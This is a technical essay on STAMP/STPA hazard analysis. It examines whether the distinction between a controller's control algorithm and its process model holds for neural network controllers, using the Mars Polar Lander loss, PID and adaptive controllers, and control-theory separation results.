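# Control algorithm and process model in neural network controllers: does STAMP's distinction hold?

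## What STAMP means by a control algorithm and a process model

System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) is a theory of how accidents happen in engineered systems, developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older accident models describe a chain of events in which one part breaks, the damage passes to the next part, and a loss eventually follows. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that these models work well for simple machinery but badly for systems that depend on software. Such systems can have an accident even when every component does what its designers planned.

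STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Aircraft have to be kept apart, for example, and the pressure in a well has to be kept below its limit. Losses happen when that control is inadequate. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, and its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops and check each loop for unsafe control actions, which are actions or failures to act that lead to a hazard in a stated context. Last, they write loss scenarios to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and in this step they use the distinction between a control algorithm and a process model.

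### One control loop

A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. In the Handbook's running example, the automatic brakes of an airliner, the controller is a computer and the controlled process is the wheel brakes. The control action is the command to brake. The feedback includes wheel speed and a signal from switches that respond to the aircraft's weight on its wheels.

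Leveson and Thomas place a process model and a control algorithm inside the controller. The process model consists of the controller's beliefs, for example that the aircraft has landed, that it is skidding, or that the pilots have rejected the take-off. The control algorithm selects the control action, given the process model, earlier inputs and outputs, and other factors. In a human controller, the corresponding parts are a mental model and decision-making rules. "Belief" is Leveson and Thomas's term, and for software it need mean only a stored value that the program treats as true.

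A process model can include beliefs about the past states of the process, its capabilities, its dynamic behaviour and what it will do next, as well as its present state. A footnote also lists the tuning constants of a common type of industrial controller. In the workshop slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) asks for a model of the system's state and of how that state can change. A controller can be right about one and wrong about the other, so it helps to name them separately. The state estimate is the part of the process model that covers the current state, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground. The dynamics model is the part that covers how the process behaves and responds, such as how many metres of runway full braking needs at a given speed.

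As a program, the loop would consist of two steps that repeat:

- beliefs = update(old beliefs, last action, new feedback)
- action = choose(beliefs, other inputs)

The function *choose* is the control algorithm, and the beliefs are the process model. The function *update* is neither, because it is a rule like the control algorithm but produces beliefs instead of actions. STAMP's diagram has no separate box for *update*, and Leveson and Thomas classify updating errors under the process model, which causes much of the difficulty discussed later.

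### How each part goes wrong

A physical controller can break or lose power, and any controller can act on an unsafe command from another controller. Where neither explains the unsafe action, the analyst looks at the algorithm and at the beliefs. Leveson and Thomas give three sources of an inadequate control algorithm:

- the implementation departs from the specified algorithm;
- the specified algorithm is itself flawed;
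- the specified algorithm becomes inadequate over time, through change or degradation.

A process model is inadequate when it does not match reality, and for this they give four sources:

- the controller receives incorrect feedback or other information;
- it receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it;
- the information arrives late or never;
- the information it needs does not exist in the design.

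A flaw in either the control algorithm or the process model can keep an aircraft's brakes from coming on when they should. The control algorithm is inadequate if processing delays inside the computer make the brake command come too late after touchdown. The process model is wrong when the anti-skid function makes the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero and the computer interprets this as the aircraft having stopped. It is also wrong when the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly to indicate a landing, so the computer continues to treat the aircraft as airborne.

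Every entry in the first list refers to a specified algorithm, so it applies only if someone has specified what the controller should do. The entries in the second list all concern information that the controller receives or fails to receive. Neither list easily covers a dynamics model that was already wrong when a designer built it into the controller, although beliefs about dynamics belong to the process model as Leveson and Thomas define it.

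The border between the lists is also blurry. The Handbook describes the assumption that an earlier command took effect as a common flaw in control algorithms. The brake computer might withhold a command because it incorrectly assumes that its last one worked and that the aircraft is already braking. A page later, a computer that withholds the command because it incorrectly believes the aircraft has already stopped is said to have a flawed process model. Both computers act on something false about the state of the aircraft. One could distinguish them by saying that the assumption is fixed in the program, while the belief is computed from feedback and could have been correct, but then the label depends on how the programmer wrote the program.

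The overlap does little harm in hazard analysis, because the lists are prompts for finding scenarios and an analyst can still find a scenario that fits under two headings. The overlap matters more when someone has to choose a repair.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme, traced the probable cause to the software that decided when to stop the descent engines. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt about this finding, though the board could not rule out other causes. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board worked from the code and from tests on the ground.

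According to the web page *Entry, Descent And Landing*, the mission's plan was for the lander to descend the last stretch at a constant speed and stop its engines when sensors in the footpads detected the ground. Engines that kept firing for more than about 50 milliseconds after contact could overturn the lander, so the designers let a single leg trigger the shutdown.

JPL describes the logic variable by variable. The software read a magnetic sensor in each leg a hundred times a second. Two consecutive positive readings set a variable for that leg, called Indicator State, to True. Once the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the software would stop the engines if any leg had an Indicator State of True and a sensor that the software had marked as healthy.

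The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, which made the sensors give a brief false signal. In tests this signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The sensors were read every 10 milliseconds, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings in a row. According to the board's reconstruction, at least one leg's Indicator State therefore changed to True. It stayed True after the false signal ended because no line of code set it back to False.

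About a minute later, the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. The software then ran a check to exclude any sensor stuck in the "on" position. Because the sensor was working and correctly showed no contact, the sensor passed. All the conditions for shutdown now held, so the engines stopped and the lander fell, hitting the surface at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the planned speed.

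Thomas teaches this case as a flaw in the process model. In his diagram, the computer wrongly registers the spacecraft as being on the ground and shuts down the engines "as specified". The decision itself is correct, since a lander should stop its engines once it has landed. On this diagnosis, the fix belongs in the feedback and in how the software interprets it. JPL's board observed, for instance, that it would have been better not to read the leg sensors until the lander was below 40 metres, when the vibration would have been over.

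In the Handbook, Leveson and Thomas instead point out that engineers expected the false signal, but the software requirements did not mention it. That omission is a flaw in the specified algorithm. JPL shows that the system-level requirements did forbid any use of the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40, but engineers left that sentence out when they carried the requirements over into the separate document the programmers used. The original sentence also did not explain that false signals were among the reasons for the rule.

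The remedies from this second diagnosis concern documents, tests and meetings. The board judged that a unit test would have caught the problem if the software requirements had included protection against the false signal. It also noted that the engineer responsible for the leg sensors probably knew about the signal but did not attend the code reviews, and it recommended that such engineers attend in future.

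The same report also states that the software "was not properly implemented". This and "as specified" can both be true, because the code conformed to the programmers' document but violated the system requirements above it. Whether the loss belongs under "wrongly implemented" or "wrongly specified" depends on which document counts as the specification.

For the lander due to fly in 2001, engineers added one line that sets Indicator State to False in every cycle before the software compares the two latest readings. The line corrects the process model, because an old sign of touchdown no longer carries over into the current cycle. It also corrects a specified procedure. Both descriptions fit because the line belongs to *update* in the two-step form of the loop, so the repair does not settle the question.

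The engineers could also have changed how the software chose its action and left the false touchdown value in place. At shutdown, the software had one value indicating that a leg had touched the ground and another indicating that the radar had just detected 40 metres, which could not both be true at the same moment. A rule that disregarded any leg already marked True at that altitude would have kept the engines running, but it would also have ignored that leg when it really touched down. A rule that required two legs to agree would have been less reliable. JPL had the legs of the 2001 lander deployed twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and in the second test, false signals on two of the three legs would have triggered a shutdown. The two-leg rule would also have given less protection against tipping over.

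STAMP allows for several explanations of the same event. Leveson discusses the airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, after a pilot typed R instead of ROZO into the navigation computer and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven ways to explain the link between the keystroke and the turn, from haste in the cockpit to the absence of an international standard for navigation databases. She argues that each one fully explains the sequence. Choosing only one may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident, and preventing the next crash requires all of them.

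This advice is sound for people who can inspect all the candidates, as JPL's board could. The board had the variable that stored part of the software's process model, the place where the code should have reset that variable, the test that used it, and two sets of requirements to compare. The accounts use different labels but agree on what the software did.

### When training produces the controller

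A neural network gives its investigators much less to work with. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. It takes in a list of numbers, such as sensor readings, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces every negative value with zero. For a network with one intermediate layer this comes to

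$$h = s(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $s$ the fixed function. The arrays $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights, and people usually count the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ among the weights as well. The intermediate values $h$ are activations. Large networks have many more layers, and some carry activations forward from one moment to the next, which gives them a memory.

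Engineers set a network's weights by training rather than choosing them one by one. They typically start from random values, run the network on examples or in a simulator, and score what it does. A training program then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the score, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. If the network controls something, the result of training is a policy, which maps what the controller has observed to what it does. A learned controller is one whose policy came from training and not from a programmer.

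Suppose engineers train such a network in a simulator to land a spacecraft. It receives leg signals, altitude and speed, and outputs a command to keep the engines firing or to stop them. On a real descent, it stops them at 40 metres. Perhaps some pattern in its activations represented "on the ground", and the rest of the network responded correctly to that pattern. Perhaps the activations tracked the altitude correctly, and later layers turned a correct estimate into the wrong command. Or perhaps no pattern represents "on the ground", and the network computes commands from readings without any such intermediate value. The flight record would look the same in every case, and the network has no variable named Indicator State that engineers could check. Whatever it has learned about how a lander falls and when to stop an engine is stored in one set of weights, which a single training process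 adjusted together.

Can anyone tell an inadequate process model from an inadequate control algorithm in such a network, and with what evidence? As with the lander, the answer affects which fix will work. Better sensors may help a network whose state estimate is wrong, but they won't help one that already has the right estimate and acts badly on it.

STPA's three sources of an inadequate algorithm all refer to an algorithm that somebody specified, and the STAMP diagram that Thomas reproduces includes "flaws in creation". People specify a great deal about a learned controller, including the shape of the network, the training data and the score that training improves, but not the rule by which it stops an engine. It is unclear whether "flawed design" describes that rule or only the choices that people made around it.

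## Controllers in which the two were never separate parts

Controllers without an identifiable place for the process model existed before neural networks. STPA covers industrial regulators that consist of little more than three tuned numbers, as well as pilots and drivers. Analysts describe these controllers in terms of a control algorithm and a process model, although nobody could remove one and leave the other intact. Whether this is legitimate depends on what "separate" means.

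### Built, altered or described separately

"Separate" may refer to how people built the controller. If one piece of software tracks the process and another chooses the actions, people built the process model and the control algorithm separately.

It may also refer to how the controller works. Two parts are separately alterable if someone can change one, leave the other as it was, and get the behaviour that the change ought to produce. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a case where this happened by mistake. A typing error on a data tape used by the attitude control software of a Titan/Centaur launcher led to the loss of the launcher and its Milstar satellite. Leveson counts the data on the tape as part of the software's process model. Correcting the tape would have repaired that model without changing the program.

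Alternatively, the process model and control algorithm may be separate only in the analyst's description. An analyst can list what information a controller needs and what it should do with that information without claiming that either has a location inside the controller.

A controller can satisfy one of these claims and not another. An engineer might work out two numbers on paper, one for the process and one for the desired behaviour, and store only their ratio in the controller. A controller that nobody built in parts might still have parts that respond independently, but showing this would take experiments.

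### What a hazard analysis needs

Most of STPA requires very little knowledge of a controller's insides. Leveson and Thomas call their control structure a functional model and warn against reading it as a physical one. They first use process models to work out which feedback a design needs. The brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and it needs wheel speeds to determine that. "Belief" here means a requirement on any controller that does this job, and analysts can write it down before anyone chooses the hardware.

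When analysts go on to list unsafe control actions, Leveson and Thomas tell them to leave out the controller's beliefs. Each entry has to give the actual conditions that make the action unsafe, so "Autobrake brakes during a normal take-off" is correct, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not. Analysts include beliefs later, in the loss scenarios, as possible causes.

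Leveson and Thomas don't always draw the line between control algorithm and process model in the same place. In an appendix, they say the control algorithm both generates control actions and keeps the controller's models accurate. An error in updating a model is then a flaw in the algorithm, though their main chapter puts it under the process model. Some designs have a separate component for updating, but "if it is separate, that won't matter", they write. They add in a footnote that logically separated software is easier to implement and change, and perhaps easier to verify. Those are good reasons for a programmer to separate the parts, but an analyst can write the same scenarios either way.

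Leveson's book separates the algorithm from the process model even less strictly. Leveson writes that a process model may be "embedded in the control logic", and that the model in a simple thermostat contains the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a few control laws. The set point is a goal and a control law is a rule for acting, so this process model includes things one would expect to find in the algorithm. Leveson also notes that the process model designed into a system may be wrong from the beginning, a case that the Handbook's list of sources leaves out.

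To find scenarios, then, analysts using STAMP need only describe the control algorithm and process model separately. To choose a repair, they also need the controller to respond to better feedback or a corrected rule as it would if the two were separate parts, though nobody has to look inside it. Leveson and Thomas come close to this point when they tell analysts never to stop at "flawed process model" but to find the reason for the flaw, because the phrase alone gives too little information to design a safeguard. For example, TCAS, an airborne collision-avoidance system, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, yet pilots can restart it in the air. An analyst who knows this can easily see that the starting values need fixing.

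### One number for an aim and a belief

The industrial regulator with three tuned numbers is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It subtracts a measurement from a target to get an error $e$, and computes its output $u$ from that error:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

In a PID controller, the proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps correcting for an offset that persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp an overshoot. Engineers tune the controller by choosing a constant, called a gain, for each term. Leveson and Thomas write in a footnote that the three terms represent beliefs about the dynamics of the process, and that the loop may become unstable if those beliefs are wrong.

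The formula itself contains no statement about any process. A simpler case shows how a gain could represent a belief. Suppose a pump can fill or drain a tank. Let $x$ be the water level in centimetres above the target, $u$ the pump setting, and $b$ the rate at which one unit of setting changes the level. A wider tank has a smaller $b$. Then

$$\dot{x} = bu$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the level. The engineer wants any deviation to die away at a rate proportional to its size, which means $\dot{x} = -\lambda x$, with a larger $\lambda$ for a quicker return. A controller with only a proportional term sets $u = -Kx$. The level then follows $\dot{x} = -bKx$, and this matches the desired response if

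$$K = \frac{\lambda}{b}$$

Anna wants $\lambda = 2$ per minute and thinks $b = 1$. Ben wants $\lambda = 4$ and thinks $b = 2$. Both set $K = 2$, so their controllers are identical.

Suppose that $b$ is really 1 and that safety requires $\lambda = 4$. A level 10 centimetres too high should then be within 2 millimetres of the target after a minute, but with $K = 2$ it is still about 1.4 centimetres too high. Anna was right about the tank but asked for too slow a response, which is a flaw in her control algorithm. Ben's flaw was in his process model, since he asked for the right response but was wrong about the tank. Setting $K = 4$ fixes both controllers, so the difference is visible only in their design notes. It matters for the next tank they work on, because Anna needs a better requirement and Ben needs a better measurement.

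One could object that the beliefs belonged to Anna and Ben and never to the controller. Leveson describes a cruise control this way. Its designers choose an algorithm using their own model of the car, including its weight, engine power and response time, and the algorithm may do no more than set the throttle in proportion to the difference between actual and desired speed. The objection has some force, because one cannot predict the level from a fixed $K$ alone, and nothing in the controller revises $K$ when the tank behaves unexpectedly.

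A program that stores $\lambda$ and $b$ and divides one by the other behaves exactly like the program that stores $K = 2$ until someone changes a value. If maintenance staff replace the tank with a wider one, they can enter the new $b$ in the first program, and it will compute the right gain for the response the designers wanted. If the program stores only $K = 2$, staff have to know what $\lambda$ was to work out the new gain. Only the first program lets them change the model of the tank, $b$, separately from the desired response, $\lambda$, though no test of the running controllers could tell the two programs apart.

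The two STAMP texts classify failures caused by delay differently. If the pump responds half a minute late, the level settles only when $bK \times 0.5$ is less than $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. With $K = 2$ and $b = 1$, the product is 1 and the level settles. On a narrower tank with $b = 2$, the product is 2 and the level rises and falls in growing swings. By the Handbook's footnote, this gain represents a false belief about the tank, but Leveson's book lists delays that designers failed to allow for under unsafe control algorithms.

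The controller's information about the present is easier to isolate. Anyone can give a PID controller a false level reading without changing its gains. The integral term also stores information about the present, though less explicitly. Suppose the tank with $b = 1$ leaks 3 centimetres a minute. The accumulated error grows until the integral term holds the pump at a setting of 3, which replaces the lost water. The term is now an estimate of the leak, although no engineer labelled it as one. If someone fixes the leak, the pump keeps adding water until the accumulated error has run down, and the level rises above the target. In STAMP's terms, the process model is out of date. So a PID controller has a state estimate that people can locate and change, while its dynamics model exists only as a way of interpreting the gains.

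### People as controllers

Nobody assumes that a pilot's process model can be separated from the pilot's control algorithm either. Leveson and Thomas list training, procedures and past experience among the influences on human decision-making. In one of their scenarios, a crew sees a fault warning from the brake computer but leaves the computer on because the operating procedures do not tell them to switch it off.

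Leveson and Thomas's appendix deliberately puts how a person chooses actions and how they update their mental model in one component, because an analyst who separates the two may overlook how they interact. Like the brake computer that assumes its last command worked, a person will probably assume that a command was carried out, and will unconsciously update their mental model even if the automation blocked it. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers can check software for this error but find it harder to rule out in people.

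Other work on STPA makes a finer division. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis supervised by Leveson, France (2017) argues that STPA makes analysts consider how conditions lead to human "errors" but gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, directs analysts to the interactions between people and automation, and to the reasons an unsafe action may have looked appropriate. She applied it to four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation, and used the results to compare how each design would affect safety through the driver's behaviour.

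France had also studied automated parking with engineers from General Motors. The group's slides, *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), show the human controller with one box for updating the process model and another for devising control actions. The process model between them covers process states, process behaviours and the environment. This is close to the two-step loop of *update* and *choose*, and the entries for states and behaviours correspond to the state estimate and the dynamics model. The extra boxes prompt more specific questions, such as whether the driver knew that the car was steering itself, and whether she knew what it would do if she touched the wheel. Such a diagram can still capture the interaction that worries Leveson and Thomas, as long as the analyst remembers that a person's last action is one of the inputs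 to *update*.

France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, tried the extension on a pilot's control of pitch during recovery from a stall, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. According to Leveson and Thomas's summary, a pressure probe iced over on that flight, and the autopilot switched itself off because it could no longer measure airspeed. The electronic flight controls kept working, but in a mode without stall protection. A nose-up command could seem harmless to a pilot who believed the protection was still active, but it would be a bad decision by a pilot who knew it was gone. An analyst therefore needs evidence of what the pilot believed, as well as the record of the command.

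*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) gives such an account of another crash, in which the pilot flying commanded the nose up at low airspeed. The pilot, in this account, believed that thrust was increasing or would increase to match the pitch, that the autothrottle would "wake up" and add thrust by itself, and that both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering, were off. Some of these beliefs are about the current state, and others are about how the automation behaves. Thomas links them to gaps in the feedback. The pilot had no indication of the state of the other pilot's flight director, and too little information to tell whether the autothrottle would leave its "hold" mode.

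Investigators can check claims like these by interviewing survivors, listening to cockpit recordings, reading the manuals and finding out what instructors taught about the autothrottle. They can also put other pilots in a simulator, display the autothrottle's mode more clearly, and see whether those pilots add thrust. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people misremember and defend themselves. Leveson also points out that operators change their control algorithms with experience, so an operator may not have followed the written procedure. But when a pilot's testimony fits the recording and the training manual, the analyst has evidence of what the pilot believed that doesn't depend on the action the belief is meant to explain.

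Engineers have different evidence about a neural network than about a human controller, and in some respects they have more. Leveson writes that human controllers are harder to analyse than software because with software "at least the algorithm is known and can be evaluated". This is only partly true of a trained network. Its engineers know every weight, and they can rerun the same input and record all the activations, which is far more access than anyone has to a pilot's brain. They may also have kept the complete training data. But the data for a landing network may contain only readings, commands and scores, whereas a pilot's training manual may contain a sentence about what the autothrottle does in "hold". If the network outputs only engine commands, nobody can ask it whether it had registered a touchdown.

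### Controllers that adjust themselves

Leveson contrasts people, who revise their control algorithms as they go, with automated controllers, whose algorithms are basically static apart from occasional updates. Adaptive controllers are an exception. Engineers use them for processes that change in ways nobody can specify in advance. These controllers come in two main forms.

An indirect scheme estimates the process and then calculates a control law from the estimate. In the tank example, $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 1$. If the pump wears until $b$ is 0.5, a setting of −4 lowers the level by 2 centimetres a minute instead of 4. An indirect controller detects this change, revises its estimate of $b$ to 0.5 and computes $K = 2/0.5 = 4$.

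A direct scheme adjusts the control law without estimating $b$ at all. After each disturbance it computes the level $x_m$ that the desired response would produce, starting from the same point as the real level, and changes the gain according to the difference:

$$\dot{K} = \gamma\,x\,(x - x_m)$$

The positive constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the gain changes. If the water is above the target and higher than it should be by now, both factors are positive and $K$ rises. The designer has to know that a positive setting raises the level, but does not have to know by how much. If disturbances keep pushing the level off target, $K$ also approaches 4.

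The two schemes arrive at the same gain, but they respond differently when the requirement changes. If the operators now want $\lambda = 4$, the indirect controller divides by its stored estimate and sets $K = 8$ at once. The direct controller has to raise $K$ from 4 to 8 through further disturbances, because it has kept no separate record of the worn pump. Designers of an indirect scheme choose to build two parts that they can alter separately, and control theory has results on when this separation loses no performance. In the direct scheme, only the aim is stored separately. While the gain is still too low, an analyst could say either that the controller has not yet registered the wear or that it has not yet corrected its rule, and nothing inside the controller would favour one description over the other.

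In the early 2000s, NASA tested a neural network in a controller of this general kind on a modified F-15 fighter called the NF-15B. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the project aimed to let the pilot use normal control inputs after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces, and perform certain manoeuvres better than standard controls allowed. The design combined an adaptive neural network with an inversion controller, which uses a model of the aircraft to work back from a desired motion to the commands that should produce it. Ladkin explains that in adaptive systems like this, the network receives the same sensor signals as the conventional control algorithm, and its output modifies the commands to the actuators.

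The tank roughly illustrates how such a combination can work. An inversion controller that stores $b = 1$ and aims for $\lambda = 2$ will command $u = -2x$, but with the worn pump the right command is $-4x$. A network that learns to add the missing $-2x$ restores the intended response, while the stored value of $b$ stays wrong. An analyst who inspected only the inversion controller would find an incorrect model of the pump in a system that was working properly. The network's contribution can't be classified on its own either, since $-2x$ is the right addition only for this aim and this error.

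Ladkin's main target is a technical report from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which also divides an AI system into a "model" and an "algorithm" but doesn't use the terms as STAMP does. The model represents the information that the application needs, and the algorithm uses the model and other inputs to infer something, such as a prediction. On Ladkin's reading, the model contains everything that belongs to AI, and the algorithm is conventional software that engineers can check by established methods. He objects that adaptive controllers don't fit this division because they output commands, not predictions. This argument is weak because, as Ladkin acknowledges, the report offers prediction only as an example. His diagrams support a better argument, since they show the neural network inside the controller that issues commands, where established checks on a conventional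 algorithm would miss what the network had learned. Even so, he draws a separate model between the sensors and the controller to keep track of the vehicle and its surroundings. As with the PID controller, information about the present is kept in a separate component, and the control law is not divided.

Analysts can account for self-adjustment in STPA by adding a controller to the diagram. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) treats the part of a system that makes adaptations as a controller, and the part it adapts as the controlled process. Analysts can then record an error in the adjustment itself, for instance when a self-adaptive function in an autonomous vehicle retunes the electronic brakes so that they work less well than conditions require. Diemert and Weber also classify adaptations by whether engineers can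 show beforehand that every option is safe. If they can't, the system has to assess the options while it runs. A network whose weights keep changing in flight would probably belong in the second class, since nobody can list all the settings it might reach.

For the direct scheme, this method would separate the rule that adjusts $K$ from the control law that uses it, but $K$ would still combine an aim with a belief. The adapting part in Diemert and Weber's diagram has a similar mixture. Its components monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and they share a store of knowledge that Diemert and Weber regard as a process model. That store can contain a model of the goals as well as models of the system and its environment.

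## What control theory proves about separation

In control theory, separation is a theorem about when a controller can be split into two components without performing worse. The classic version covers a process that follows linear equations, with random disturbances and sensor errors that have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Performance is measured by a penalty that grows with the square of each deviation from the target and of each control effort. Engineers call this the LQG problem, for linear, quadratic and Gaussian. One component estimates the state, the other acts on the estimate, and no other controller with the same measurements has a lower expected penalty.

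### The state estimate separates, the dynamics model does not

Let $x_t$ be the state at time $t$, $u_t$ the action and $y_t$ the sensor reading. Then

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t$$

where $A$ describes how the state develops on its own, $B$ how actions change it, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The terms $w_t$ and $v_t$ are the disturbance and the sensor error. The optimal controller repeats two steps:

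$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = p + L\,(y_{t+1} - Cp) \;\text{ with }\; p = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t, \qquad u_t = -K\hat{x}_t$$

The first step of the two-step loop, *update*, is the Kalman filter. It makes a prediction $p$ from the old estimate and the last action, then corrects it by a multiple $L$ of the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The second step, *choose*, multiplies the estimate by a gain $K$.

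*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the design procedure. Engineers work out $K$ as if they knew the state exactly, design the filter from the sensor and noise models, and then apply the same $K$ to the filter's estimate in place of the true state. This substitution is known as certainty equivalence.

Separation works because the expected cost splits into a part the controller can influence and a part it can't. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the estimation error. If the state is a single number, then $x^2 = \hat{x}^2 + 2\hat{x}e + e^2$. Given the readings so far, $e$ is zero on average, so the middle term averages to zero. The controller can influence $\hat{x}^2$ but not the average of $e^2$, which measures the uncertainty, because the filter accounts exactly for the effect of each action. The controller can therefore treat the estimate as the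 true state.

According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early proofs of the separation principle overlooked that a nonlinear control rule makes the signals in the loop non-Gaussian. But the principle doesn't depend on Gaussian noise. *Mean Field Approach to Stochastic Control with Partial Information* (2019) attributes it to the linear equations and the quadratic cost, and finds that Gaussian distributions only make the estimate easier to compute.

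The theorem separates less than the two components suggest. The formula for the gain is

$$K = (R + B^{\top}PB)^{-1}B^{\top}PA$$

where $R$ is the cost of effort, and designers compute $P$ from $A$, $B$ and the costs. So $A$ and $B$ enter both the gain and the filter. The sensor and noise models enter only the filter, and the costs enter only the gain. In STAMP's terms, the state estimate separates from the control algorithm. The dynamics model does not, although it belongs to the process model too.

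The tank from the previous section shows what this means for a repair. Suppose the controller changes the pump setting once a minute, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t + w_t$. If there is no penalty on pumping, the best gain is $K = 1/b$, which is meant to bring the estimated level to the target in one step. Let $L$ be one half, so the filter averages its prediction and the reading. The designers assumed $b = 1$, but the pump has worn and $b$ is now 0.5. The level starts 10 centimetres too high, the first estimate is correct, and for simplicity there is no noise during the three minutes considered here.

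| Where staff correct $b$ | Level after 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| In the filter only | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| In the gain only | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| In both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If staff correct only the gain, the pump setting is −20 and the level goes straight to the target. But the filter still assumes a strong pump and predicts a level of −10. It averages this with the reading of 0 and estimates −5, so the pump adds 5 centimetres of water that the tank doesn't need. The controller's one error about the pump's strength made both the gain and the state estimate wrong, so staff have to correct it in two places.

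### Actions that provide information

In the LQG problem, no action can make the estimate more accurate. In the early 1960s, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied problems where actions can. He called this dual control, because an action both steers the process and provides information about it.

Suppose the tank is exactly on target and its sensor is perfect, but $b$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. In a minute, a delivery will add 10 centimetres of water, and the controller can then set the pump only once to remove it. A certainty-equivalent controller uses the average, $b = 1$, and sets the pump to −10. The level ends 5 centimetres off target for either value of $b$, which is a squared error of 25. A setting of −8 leaves the level either 6 centimetres too high or 2 too low, which lowers the average squared error to 20.

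Running the pump at 0.1 now, while nothing needs correcting, is better still. The level moves by either 0.5 or 1.5 mm, which reveals $b$, and the pump can then remove exactly the extra water. A controller that acts only on the estimated level would never do this, because the level is on target. The indirect adaptive scheme described earlier wouldn't either, because it estimates $b$ from whatever data arrive.

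Designers can again separate the estimator from the decision rule by treating $b$ as a hidden part of the state. The estimator then tracks the probability of each value of $b$, and the decision rule has to use these probabilities, not just a best guess. But this moves $b$ from the dynamics model to the state estimate, so the boundary between the model and the estimate depends on what the designers treat as fixed.

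### Two controllers with different information

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with linear equations, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise in which the best linear rules are not optimal. Two operators on successive shifts at the tank could face this problem. The initial deviation is random, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The first operator reads it exactly and can change it. The second can then pump to correct what remains, but his gauge has an error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and he has no record of what she read or did. The total cost is 0.04 times the square of her change plus the square of the final deviation, and his pumping adds nothing to it.

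With the best linear rules, the expected cost is about 0.96. The operators can reduce it to about 0.40 if the first always moves the level to either +5 or −5, whichever is on the same side of the target as the starting level. The second can then almost always tell from his gauge which of the two levels it is, and remove the deviation. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) traces this two-point strategy to Witsenhausen's own paper. The first operator's action also gives the second information about the level, so her best rule depends on how he will interpret his gauge.

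According to *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), the counterexample differs from the usual problem because the second stage lacks information about the past. Linear rules can still be optimal if the first operator's changes are penalized heavily enough. A preprint from October 2026, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claims to give the exact threshold.

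Separation therefore depends on the equations and on what information a controller has when it acts. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) calls the latter the information pattern and treats it as the main factor. A single controller that remembers all its readings and actions has a pattern that favours separation. However, STPA diagrams often contain several controllers that don't share all their information, such as a flight crew and a brake computer. A single network can have a similar problem if it receives only the current reading and has no memory of earlier readings and actions.

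### Belief states

Most processes are not linear, but a weaker form of separation applies to many of them. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the process is in a hidden state $s$, and an action $a$ moves it to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The controller then receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s')$. Its belief state $\beta$ gives the probability of each hidden state, and changes by Bayes' rule:

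$$\beta'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s)}{\Pr(o \mid \beta, a)}$$

The sum predicts the process's state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a lander is still under its parachute, and the chance that it has touched down since the last reading is one in a thousand. Suppose also that a leg sensor gives a positive reading 99 per cent of the time on the ground and 20 per cent of the time while the legs unfold. After one positive reading, the probability that the lander is on the ground is 0.00099 divided by (0.00099 + 0.1998), or about half a per cent, so a controller that computed this probability would continue the descent.

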